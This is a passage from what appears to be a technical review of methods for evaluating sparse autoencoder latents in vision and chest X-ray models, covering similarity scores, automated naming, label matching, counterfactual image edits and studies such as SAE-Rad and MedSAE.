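The same latents can get very different scores depending on which encoder is used to compare the images. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the original neurons in CLIP's last layer scored 0.48 instead of 0.01, and the average Matryoshka latent at a factor of 4 scored 0.62 instead of 0.23. Much of this difference disappears when the latents are scored relative to the neurons. With CLIP, the average latent closes 27% of the gap between the neurons' score and a perfect score, compared with 22% with DINOv2.

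Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, traced the problem to how close together an encoder places its embeddings. On a subset of ImageNet, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and the latents' scores followed the same order. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting the score alongside the uniform level and the result for an autoencoder with random directions.

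Subtracting the uniform level doesn't help if the encoder can't tell the relevant findings apart. For example, we can use two hypothetical encoders to score both a latent that responds only to effusions and one that responds equally often to effusions and pacemakers.

| Comparison encoder | Similarity, same finding | Similarity, different findings | Score, effusion latent | Score, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
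| Separates the findings | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Places all chest X-rays close together | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The mixed latent scores almost the same as the pure one with the encoder that places all chest X-rays close together. Using a medical encoder may not prevent this, since the lookalike pairs in *MediConfusion* are close together in BiomedCLIP, an encoder built for biomedical images. Conversely, if an encoder separates bedside X-rays from those taken standing, a latent that responds reliably to effusions in both would score lower than one that responds only to bedside X-rays.

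Using the model being explained as the comparison encoder makes the score partly circular. A latent is active when an embedding points partly along its direction, so the images that activate it already share something in that embedding space. Pach and colleagues mostly avoided this by judging CLIP's latents with DINOv2.

### Rare, broad and duplicate latents

A latent can get a perfect score by responding to two copies of the same picture. This may help explain why the best latent reached 1.00 in every dictionary with an expansion factor of 64. In four of CLIP's five tested layers, such a dictionary has 65,536 latents, more than the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. With roughly 20 active latents per image, each latent would be active on about 15 validation images on average, and some on far fewer.

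This can easily happen with medical data. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan are nearly identical, so a latent that was active on ten consecutive slices of one patient would score close to 1 without representing anything that recurs in other patients. Leaving out pairs from the same patient would prevent this. As a simpler precaution, the satellite study did not score latents that were active on fewer than 20 samples.

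Experiments that train models to raise the score show the same weakness. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added the score to the training loss of several types of autoencoder, which brought latents closer to ImageNet's classes. For BatchTopK on CLIP embeddings, the average share of a latent's active images that belonged to its most common class rose from 14% to 46%. But with the strongest setting on another model, SigLIP2, nearly 40% of latents dropped to a score of zero. When the team fine-tuned whole image models this way, the models initially overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, and the team had to add a layer to prevent this.

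Latents for broad concepts also tend to score lower. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with five groups of latents sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first and most general group to 0.24 in the last. A latent for all birds would activate on less similar images than a latent for flamingos, but it would not be less monosemantic if "bird" is on the list of concepts. Similarly, a latent for all lung opacities could score below one for a particular type of consolidation.

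The score also doesn't detect duplicates, because it is computed for one latent at a time. Two identical effusion latents would get the same score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which evaluates sparse autoencoders on image models, therefore measures redundancy separately, as the highest cosine similarity between the directions of two different latents.

Pach and colleagues looked for duplicates among 12,288 latents by comparing the 16 training images that activated each latent most strongly. Only about 0.02% of pairs shared any images, and only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images. They took this as evidence that the latents represent distinct concepts. However, ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training images per class. Two latents that responded to the same class but ranked its images independently would share only 0.2 of their top 16 images on average,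 so this test would miss most such duplicates.

### A version without a comparison encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a variant, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, that needs no comparison encoder. It treats two images as alike if they activate mostly the same latents. For each pair of images that activate the latent under test, it divides the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, and averages the results over all pairs. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data.

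Across 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3 embeddings, the two scores ranked latents similarly, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93. For CLIP, where the original score is more inflated, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The team tested whether autoencoders with higher average scores had latents that mattered more for classification. They trained a simple classifier on the latents, set the four most important latents for a class to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. For CLIP, this loss correlated at 0.86 with the new score and 0.65 with the original one. For DINOv3, the correlation was slightly higher with the original score, at 0.89 against 0.88.

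Duplicate latents are a particular problem for the variant because they can raise its score. If two images each have ten active latents and share only the one under test, their overlap is 1 in 19, or 0.05. If one of the other nine on each image is a duplicate of that latent, the overlap rises to 2 in 18, or 0.11, although the latent is no purer. The variant also relies on context. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, and they recommend the score especially for natural images. In chest X-rays, latents for the view or the body region could be active on nearly every image and make images with unrelated findings score as similar.

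Medical researchers have also measured monosemanticity in other ways. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) combined correlations, entropy and automatic naming to assess latents from a chest X-ray model. Wesp and colleagues used an organ-based score for their CT and MRI latents.

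## Testing latents against names, expert annotations and edited images

A high similarity score shows that a latent's activating images look alike, but not whether they share a finding, a scanner or a patient's posture. Three other tests link latents to particular concepts. In automated naming, one model describes what activates a latent and another uses the description to predict which examples will activate it. Annotation matching compares a latent's activations with labels people gave the images. Image editing tests whether changing one attribute of an image also changes the latent's activation.

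### Naming a latent and testing the name

A dictionary usually has too many latents for experts to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the task for language models.

1. Record when each latent is active across a large body of text.
2. Show a language model 40 passages that activate the latent and ask for a short description.
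3. Give a second model, the judge, only the description and a mixture of other passages, and ask which of them activate the latent.

The detection score is the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the detection score.

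Whether a score is good depends on the test set. *DECODE* (2026) samples activating examples evenly from four bands of activation strength and treats 0.5 as chance. *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 passages: two of the most strongly activating, two drawn with a preference for strong activation, and ten random ones. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of them, or 71%.

For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts an older version of the test, in which the judge predicts how strongly each part of an input activates the latent. A captioning model describes each square in a 4 by 4 grid of the image. A language model then infers the latent's concept from the captions and activations of five images, and predicts the activations for ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder,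 image model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one of these combinations reduced the score to about zero, so the captions contain relevant information.

A survey compared the language model's scores with those of people doing the same task. The two correlated at 0.62, but the comparison covered only 14 images and two latents, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Most descriptions used generic words, partly because captions lose visual detail, so a low score can result from a poor caption or a poor latent. The scores did not correlate with the MonoSemanticity score.

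Wesp and colleagues used an easier test for their CT and MRI latents. For each of the 100 latents with the highest organ-based scores, they selected five dissimilar images from the 20 that activated it most strongly. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote a description from these images and from metadata such as the type of scan and the body region. A separate MedGemma judge then saw the same five images and picked from five descriptions, one of which was correct. The judge saw no images that activated the latent weakly or not at all, so the test can't show whether the description would fit those images too. If the other four descriptions concerned different body regions, the judge could pick the right one from a phrase like "abdominal CT" alone.

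### What the strongest images leave out

The examples that activate a latent most strongly in one dataset can suggest a simple meaning that doesn't hold in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to song titles, judging by the sentences in one dataset that activated it most strongly. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset, the ones that activated it most strongly had nothing to do with song titles. Stevens and colleagues found a latent in a dictionary for DINOv2 that was active on images of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. A latent named from one hospital's scans could likewise seem to have a different meaning on another hospital's scans.

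As the operating-room latent showed, a latent can also have a second meaning at weaker activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to activate a language-model neuron within different ranges. If a latent behaves the same way, its top images all come from the highest range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without naming them, by asking a judge to find the one example that doesn't belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for examples from the strongest tenth of activations than from the weakest tenth, but even the weakest gave results well above chance.

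Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a latent's strongest examples were precise but missed much of its remaining activity, while those based on examples from its full range of activity could be too broad to be informative. A broad description can still pass a detection test. For example, a latent described as responding to proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" had a detection score of 0.68.

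A hypothetical chest X-ray latent shows how this happens. Of the images that activate it, 60% show effusions and activate it strongly, and the other 40% show pacemakers and activate it weakly. Of the images that don't activate it, 30% show some other finding or device. Activating and non-activating images count equally, and the judge makes no visual mistakes.

| Description | Score, strongest images only | Score, full range |
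|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Any abnormal finding or device | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pleural effusion or pacemaker | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effusion name looks perfect when the test uses only the images that activate the latent most strongly, but the vague name scores higher over the full range of activations. The accurate description scores 1.00 even though the latent mixes two concepts, because the detection score measures how well a description fits and not how many concepts it contains, so someone still has to read the description and decide whether it names one concept.

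The score also depends on which non-activating images are used. If they were all normal X-rays, the vague name would also score 1.00. Using images with findings that resemble the proposed concept would make it harder for a vague name to pass the test.

Automatic names can also be wrong in ways that top images don't reveal. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to show the same picture with a latent switched on and off. The image pairs showed that a latent automatically named "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding railway line rather than for rails anywhere in the picture.

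### Matching latents to human labels

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with labels that people had already given to images, so their test needs no written names. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of images from CUB and COCO. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero, so latents and attributes can both be written as lists of ones and zeros.

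The F1 score measures how well two such lists agree. Precision, P, is the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute. Recall, R, is the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active. The score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One-to-one matching pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1. This underrates a dictionary that splits an attribute among several latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), a greedy procedure that builds a small group of latents for each attribute.

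1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Remove the images on which that latent is active from the list still to be matched.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images.
4. Treat the group as active on an image if any of its latents is active, which is a logical OR. Keep the new latent only if it raises the group's F1 for the full attribute.
5. Repeat until F1 stops rising or the group has three latents.

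Their recommended version chooses latents by F0.5, which is 1.25PR / (0.25P + R). It gives more weight to precision, since later latents can cover images that the first one missed but cannot undo its false alarms. (The paper's formula for the final score shows a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR.)

In the following made-up example, radiologists have labelled eight chest X-rays for effusion. Latent C responds to X-rays taken at the bedside, which often show effusions.

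| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| A: large effusions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B: small effusions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| C: bedside X-rays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| D: very large effusions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
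| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

One-to-one matching selects C, although C doesn't encode effusion. FBMP starts with A, which leaves effusion images 4 and 5 uncovered. B matches these two best, and A and B together reach an F1 of 0.91. No effusion images remain, so the procedure stops. Combining the three latents with the highest individual F1 scores would give C, A and D. That group scores 0.83, no better than C alone, because A and D cover only images that C already covers.

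In the experiments, too, joined latents matched attributes better than single ones for all four types of autoencoder tested (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU). How the latents were selected also mattered. For a Matryoshka autoencoder on COCO, groups of ten latents chosen by their individual F1 scored 0.08 with 256 latents in the dictionary and 0.16 with 2,048. Groups chosen by FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40 at the same sizes. Each score is the gain over an untrained autoencoder, because a wide dictionary will contain some good matches by chance. When the team allowed groups of up to 20 latents on the bird data, half of the 312 attributes needed five or fewer.

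Combining latents with a logical OR works for a concept that training has divided into cases, such as large and small effusions, but not for one that exists only as a combination of latents. In the earlier "striped belly" example, joining the two latents with OR gives a group that is active on every visible belly, striped or not. Identifying a striped belly would require both latents to be active.

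To estimate how much attribute information the embeddings contained, Klotz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a supervised probe, to predict each attribute's labels directly from the embeddings. Every autoencoder scored well below the probes, so the embeddings contained attribute information that neither single latents nor small groups of latents recovered.

Some mismatches came from the labels or how finely they divided concepts. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents lacked the label because the orange was on the bird's underside. The latents had captured the colour but not its location. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the top four images was correct. The top four images for a latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no ball in it. This latent may have responded to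 the setting instead of the object.

### Changing one attribute at a time

If a latent encodes an attribute, adding the attribute to an image should activate the latent, and removing it should have the opposite effect. Klotz and colleagues measure this with the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. Let g be 1 if any latent matched to an attribute is active on an image, and 0 otherwise. For each pair of images, the change is:

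δ = g(edited image) − g(original image)

Averaging δ over all pairs gives Δadd for the attributes that the edits add and Δrem for those they remove. The score is:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

A successful removal makes Δrem negative, so subtracting it raises the score. The maximum score is 2 when each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 when edits only remove attributes.

Suppose an editor removes the effusion from ten chest X-rays. The group "A or B" is active on nine of the originals and one of the edited images, so Δrem is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the score is 0.8. Latent C is active on the seven X-rays taken at the bedside. Removing the effusion doesn't change where the X-ray was taken, so C stays active on all seven and scores 0, which shows that one-to-one matching was wrong to prefer it.

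No suitable photographs existed, so Klotz and colleagues created two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, each edit changes one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and is meant to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. Flux2 also receives a second photograph as a reference for the new attribute. In synCOCO, each edit removes one kind of object from a scene. The team didn't add objects because that could produce unrealistic images, such as a car in a dining room.

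| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or object types | 43 | 79 |
| Average change for attributes not edited | 0.21 | 0.12 |

A classifier checked whether each edit had worked, but it missed many failures. Of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that passed this check, human reviewers rejected 903, mostly because part of the object remained. They reviewed every pair kept in synCOCO, but in synCUB they reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check of unflagged synCUB pairs, 10.7% were rejected.

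The last row of the table shows the side effects of the edits. In synCUB, latents matched to an attribute that the edit should have left unchanged still switched on or off about 21% of the time. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, and some of it may come from unintended changes by the image editor. In a radiology tool, however, it would be a serious problem if removing an effusion also changed the result for one in five other findings.

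### Trained, untrained and random units

An autoencoder with random weights has learned nothing, so a useful measure of learned concepts should be much lower for it than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained TopK autoencoder and with random activations. The matching scores were clearly lower in both cases, and TAPAScore was almost zero.

The MonoSemanticity score, by contrast, hardly differed among the three conditions on either dataset. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all latents, which it wasn't designed for, so it may still be useful for ranking individual latents. But their result is consistent with the satellite study's result for random directions, and it suggests that a high average score is only weak evidence that training has found human concepts.

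The same comparison also helps with matching scores, because F1 for an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. A wide dictionary would look better than it is if this baseline were not subtracted.

### Better matches, weaker responses

Even after this correction, wider dictionaries could match the labels better while responding less reliably to edits. The results for CLIP embeddings differed by type of autoencoder.

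| Autoencoder | Best width for matching, birds | Response to edits in wider dictionaries, birds | Response to edits in wider dictionaries, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,000 latents |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls beyond about 1,000 latents |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the matching score | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |
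| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

On birds, configurations with higher matching scores tended to respond better to edits. On scenes, this relationship was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. Researchers who choose a dictionary by matching score alone could therefore pick one whose latents track an object's surroundings more than the object itself.

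Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best number of latents probably depends on the data and the image model. With DINOv2 embeddings the decline was milder. On birds, the Matryoshka autoencoder responded best at the largest widths, but the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders rose with width, which suggests that the bird collection was too small for them. It is hard to infer from these results the right width for Wesp and colleagues' much larger collection of CT and MRI slices.

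In TopK dictionaries with 1,024 latents, 16 or 32 active latents per image gave the best balance between matching and response to edits. Treating activations as on or off worked better than a matching method that used their strength. By design, the on-or-off method penalizes a latent that signals one concept weakly and another strongly, because both levels of activation count as active.

### What a medical version would need

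Medical images rarely have labels as dense as CUB's. MS-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists linked phrases to image regions, has 1,162 annotated pairs of images and sentences covering eight diseases. Labels taken from reports are more plentiful, but a finding can be present even if the report doesn't mention it. If labels missed consolidations as often as the new readers in *CheXthought* did, and counted them as absent, a latent that detected consolidation perfectly would have a precision of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.59. A medical test set would need experts to mark every finding as present or absent, including findings that often occur together.

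It would also need pairs of images that differ in one finding. One source is X-rays of the same patient taken at different times. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) draws on a collection of 164,324 such pairs to train an editor. But the patient's position, the exposure and the tubes may also change between visits. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) restricted their training pairs to the same projection and excluded those with newly documented unrelated findings or device changes. They caution that this doesn't prove everything else stayed the same.

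Their editor comes closer to what TAPAScore requires. It inserts or removes one of six findings: effusion, enlarged heart, edema, consolidation, atelectasis or pneumothorax (air around the lung). It then restores the original pixels outside a mask, so most of the image stays identical. Of 2,400 edits requested for images from 1,200 patients, 97.4% achieved the requested change, and 93.5% did so without unwanted changes or visible defects. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image accepted 93.3% of a sample of 240. The failure rate of about 7% is lower than the roughly 10% among unreviewed synCUB pairs.

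A masked edit can still change the wrong thing, because the mask may cover the wrong area or include a device that should stay. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (2026) describes another way to confine changes to the relevant anatomy, by adjusting the generator's attention while it produces the image. Some attributes, such as the direction of the X-ray beam or the patient's age, affect the whole image, so edits to them can't be confined to a mask.

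In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited X-rays without masks and used classifiers to check which attributes changed. Their results for adding or removing effusions show how hard it is to change one finding without changing anything else. The last column measures the distance from real X-rays, so lower is better.

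| Editing method | Effusion changed as requested | Sex preserved | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 1.61 |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 1.24 |
| RadCF, their method | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.83 |

The method that nearly always changed the effusion also altered the patient's apparent sex in almost a quarter of cases. The most realistic method left about a third of the effusion edits incomplete, according to the classifier. When an edit is incomplete, a faultless effusion latent could get a low TAPAScore because the effusion is still in the edited image. Classifiers also make mistakes, so radiologists would have to review the image pairs, as Klotz and colleagues' reviewers did for synCOCO.

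In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) generated edited tissue images, and six pathologists who assessed them blind judged 96.7% of the edits consistent with the intended target. However, the method makes each edit by changing a latent in a sparse autoencoder and generating an image from the result. Testing the same autoencoder on those images would be circular, because a latent would probably respond to a change it had produced. Bender and colleagues' pairs have the same limitation when the edit follows a direction from the dictionary under test.

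Even an independent editor can leave faint traces that a latent might respond to. Researchers could check for this by running each original image through the editor with an instruction to change nothing. If an effusion latent switches off after this edit, it is responding to the editing process, so switching off when the effusion is actually removed would not be evidence that it encodes effusion.

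## What latents encode in chest X-ray models

Chest X-rays usually come with written reports, so researchers can name latents from text as well as from images. Three teams have done this on a large scale. Abdulaal and colleagues and Renzulli and colleagues trained autoencoders on the output of image models, whereas Bouzid and colleagues used the part of MAIRA-2 that writes text.

| Study | Source of the vectors | Latents | Basis for each name | Main tests |
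|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Rad-DINO, an image model | 49,152 | Reports for 10 images | Quality of generated reports, two edited latents |
| Renzulli and colleagues | Image part of MedCLIP | 8,192 | 30 images | Correlation with labels, detection on 60 images |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Language decoder of MAIRA-2 | 16,384 | 50 text samples | Detection on up to 200 text samples, steering |

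### Writing reports from latents

SAE-Rad, which Abdulaal and colleagues presented in October 2024, uses latents to write radiology reports in four steps. Rad-DINO, a version of DINOv2 adapted to chest X-rays, represents each image as a class token of 768 numbers. The team trained the autoencoder on the tokens of 239,931 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of images and reports. About 14 latents are active on an average image, and together they account for 84% of the variance in the class tokens.

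1. For each latent, collect the reports for the 10 images that activate it most strongly.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, describe what these reports have in common.
3. For a new X-ray, list the descriptions of all active latents, each with an importance score based on its activation.
4. Have Claude turn the list into a findings section of no more than six sentences. It also receives the reason for the examination and, where available, earlier reports.

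Claude received neither the images nor any reports for X-rays that left the latent inactive. Its instructions in the second step called for one specific explanation, allowed "and" to connect several elements, and discouraged "or". A latent that responded to either effusions or pacemakers would therefore have been hard to name correctly.

In the published example of this step, eight of the ten reports mention an enlarged heart, and five of those eight also mention an abnormal aorta. Claude named the latent after an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" abnormalities of the aorta, although half of the reports don't describe that combination.

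Some latents are very specific. Abdulaal and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate each of seven latents that they consider monosemantic. Five have simple names: deep brain stimulators, orthopaedic rods and screws, bowel obstruction, piercings, and X-rays with inverted brightness. The other two names combine features: catheters in the right jugular vein of patients who also have wires in the breastbone, and X-rays of women with no visible disease.

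The generated reports were competitive for their time. RadFact uses a language model to check whether the sentences of a generated report follow from the radiologist's report, and vice versa. The last column below shows agreement on 14 standard findings, weighted equally.

| System | RadFact F1 | F1 over 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the report of the most similar training image | 30.0 | 25.5 |
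| CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million X-rays | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

These scores show that the latents and their names carry clinical information, but a system can write good reports without monosemantic latents. If a latent responds to both effusions and pacemakers but its name mentions only effusions, the resulting sentence will be right whenever there is an effusion. For the last step, Claude also received a warning that some descriptions might be inaccurate and instructions to resolve conflicts by importance or by majority. Duplicate latents could help, since each would add a vote for the same finding.

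One radiologist in the third year of specialist training then reviewed 30 reports without knowing which system had produced each one. There were three reports for each of ten X-rays.

| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 | 3 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 | 8 |
| Copied report | 44 | 35 | 5 |

SAE-Rad had the fewest serious errors, but the radiologist still changed three quarters of its sentences, and ten X-rays are too few to rank the systems reliably. The radiologist also judged sentences rather than latents. A wrong sentence could come from a latent that mixes concepts, a poor name for a latent, or Claude's wording, and the study didn't separate these causes.

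### Two latents turned into pictures

Abdulaal and colleagues tested two latents more directly by generating images from them. They trained a diffusion model to generate a chest X-ray from a Rad-DINO class token. They then encoded a real X-ray, set one latent's activation to 15, rebuilt the class token, added back the reconstruction error and generated an image from the result. They generated a second image with the same latent set to zero.

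Raising the pacemaker latent added a pacemaker to the generated image, and setting it to zero removed the device. The latent for an enlarged heart behaved the same way. Subtracting one generated image from another gave a rough outline of the area the latent had changed.

This is useful evidence because a mixed direction could have added something else to the picture, such as a breathing tube alongside the pacemaker. But the team chose both latents after looking at the images that activated them most strongly, and judged the results by eye. They give no success rate over many patients, and two latents are a tiny part of a dictionary of 49,152. The test also shows how changing a latent alters the picture, not which real X-rays activate it, so a latent whose direction adds a clean pacemaker could still be weakly active on images without one.

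### Counting the labels behind a latent

Renzulli and colleagues measured all their latents against the same set of labels. They used MedCLIP, which matches chest X-rays with reports and represents each image as 512 numbers. Their autoencoder, MedSAE, has 16 times as many latents, but 30% of them are dead. About 16 latents are active per image, and these account for 98% of the variance.

The team first checked whether MedCLIP's embeddings add up in the way a sparse autoencoder assumes. They placed two X-rays in opposite corners of a blank canvas, computed an embedding of the composite, and approximated it with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. Across 100,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the composite's embedding was 0.97. However, the similarity would also be high if most chest X-rays had nearly the same embedding. The test also doesn't cover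 two findings in one chest, where an effusion can hide a consolidation.

Renzulli and colleagues measured monosemanticity using entropy, which is low when a latent's correlations concentrate on a few labels. Their test images came from CheXpert, with 200 for each of 14 labels.

1. Correlate the latent's activation with each label.
2. Ignore the signs of the correlations and divide each by their total. This gives 14 shares, p, that add up to 1.
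3. Compute the entropy of the shares in bits.

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

The entropy is 0 if the latent correlates with only one label, and 3.81 if it correlates equally with all 14. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted labels that would produce it.

The average entropy was 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's own neurons and 2.25 bits for the latents, equivalent to a drop from about 5.2 labels to about 4.8. Even this small difference may overstate the improvement, because the team also used entropy to choose among autoencoder settings. The latents' figure is therefore the best of several candidates on these images, while the neurons' figure involved no such selection.

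The entropy measure can't reach zero for most findings, because the labels correlate with each other. A perfect effusion latent would be active at equal strength on every image with the effusion label and on no others. It would correlate with every other label exactly as the effusion label does, so its entropy would depend entirely on the labels.

| How the effusion label relates to the other 13 | Entropy of a perfect effusion latent | Equivalent number of labels |
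|---|---|---|
| No correlation with any of them | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.3 with three of them, 0 with the rest | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Every image has exactly one label, and all are equally common | 2.85 | 7.2 |

In the last row, findings never occur together, so an effusion rules out the other 13 labels, and a perfect effusion latent has a correlation of −1/13 with each of them. The calculation ignores signs, so these 13 correlations together count as much as the latent's correlation with effusion. As a result, the perfect latent would score worse than the average MedCLIP neuron.

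In the same case, a much less selective latent can score better. Suppose its average activation is high for effusions, low for pneumothorax and halfway between for each of the other 12 labels. It correlates with only two labels and has an entropy of 1 bit, although it is active on most images. Conversely, a latent for piercings would probably correlate weakly with many labels and have a high entropy, simply because CheXpert has no label for them.

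CheXpert images can have several labels, so none of the rows describes the real data exactly. The entropy of the labels, with each label treated as a latent, would be a better reference point than zero. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how close 2.25 bits is to the best possible value.

### Names that join several findings

Renzulli and colleagues also had a small version of MedGemma name the latents from images. For each latent, they gave it the 15 images with the strongest activations and 15 from around the middle of the range. MedGemma then used each name to classify 30 images that activated the latent and 30 others.

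The team lists 21 different names for latents with an accuracy of at least 70%, the best reaching 82%. It found only two for MedCLIP's neurons, but there are 16 times as many latents as neurons. If the team scored every unit, the two neurons are 0.39% of 512, and the 21 latents are 0.26% of 8,192, or 0.37% of those that aren't dead. The true share of latents could be higher, because the list leaves out repeated names, and the paper doesn't report how many units of either kind the team scored. A larger share of latents than neurons does reach high accuracy in the paper's detection accuracy curves, which don't depend on the number of units.

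Some high scores could also be luck. A judge guessing on 60 images would get at least 42 (70%) right about once in 750 attempts, so about eight of the roughly 5,700 live latents would have names that score 70% or more by chance. To check for such artefacts, Renzulli and colleagues shuffled the names among the latents and repeated the test. High accuracies became less common, so at least some names fit their own latents better than they fit others. The control doesn't show that those latents each encode only one concept.

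The names themselves suggest that many don't.

| Content of the name | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, in some cases trapped in pockets | 3 |
| Infiltrates, consolidation or edema | 5 |
| Normal X-ray | 2 |
| Enlarged heart or lung congestion, in combination with each other or with edema | 4 |
| A lung finding or pneumothorax with tubes, lines or a heart device | 4 |
| Other combinations, such as effusion with edema | 3 |

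Eleven of the 21 names combine findings or devices that a radiologist could report separately. A latent with such a name could respond to either finding, only to both together, or to just one that often appears alongside the other. The detection test can't distinguish these cases if the test images usually show both findings.

One latent's name combines a severe pneumothorax with air under the skin and several tubes. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so the two often appear together. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier that scored 0.94 at detecting pneumothorax when a drain was visible and 0.77 when none was, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A latent that detected only the drain could have received much the same name as one that detected the pneumothorax.

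Some names still overlap after repeated ones are removed. One latent is called "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and another "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". Two more names differ only in whether pockets of fluid are "possible" or present. Merging names that mean nearly the same thing would leave about 16 of the 21.

### Latents in the part that writes text

Bouzid and colleagues studied latents further from the image. MAIRA-2 passes an X-ray through an image encoder and feeds the result, along with text, into a 32-layer language decoder. The team took 34.7 million training vectors from a middle layer of this decoder, using 158,555 examples with up to three X-rays each. They kept only one vector per X-ray, so at most 1.4% of the training vectors come from image positions, although the decoder can carry image information into the later text vectors.

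The language model GPT-4o named the latents from text alone, with a placeholder in place of each X-ray. For each latent, it received up to 25 text samples from the top tenth of the latent's activations and an equal number that didn't activate it. Scoring used up to 100 samples from the top fifth of activations and 100 non-activating ones. The team also tried replacing the image with the findings section, but this didn't produce more latents with good names.

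| Detection F1 | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 288 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | About 8,500 | 52% |
| Below 0.5 | 7,500 | 46% |
| Too few samples to score | 85 | 0.5% |

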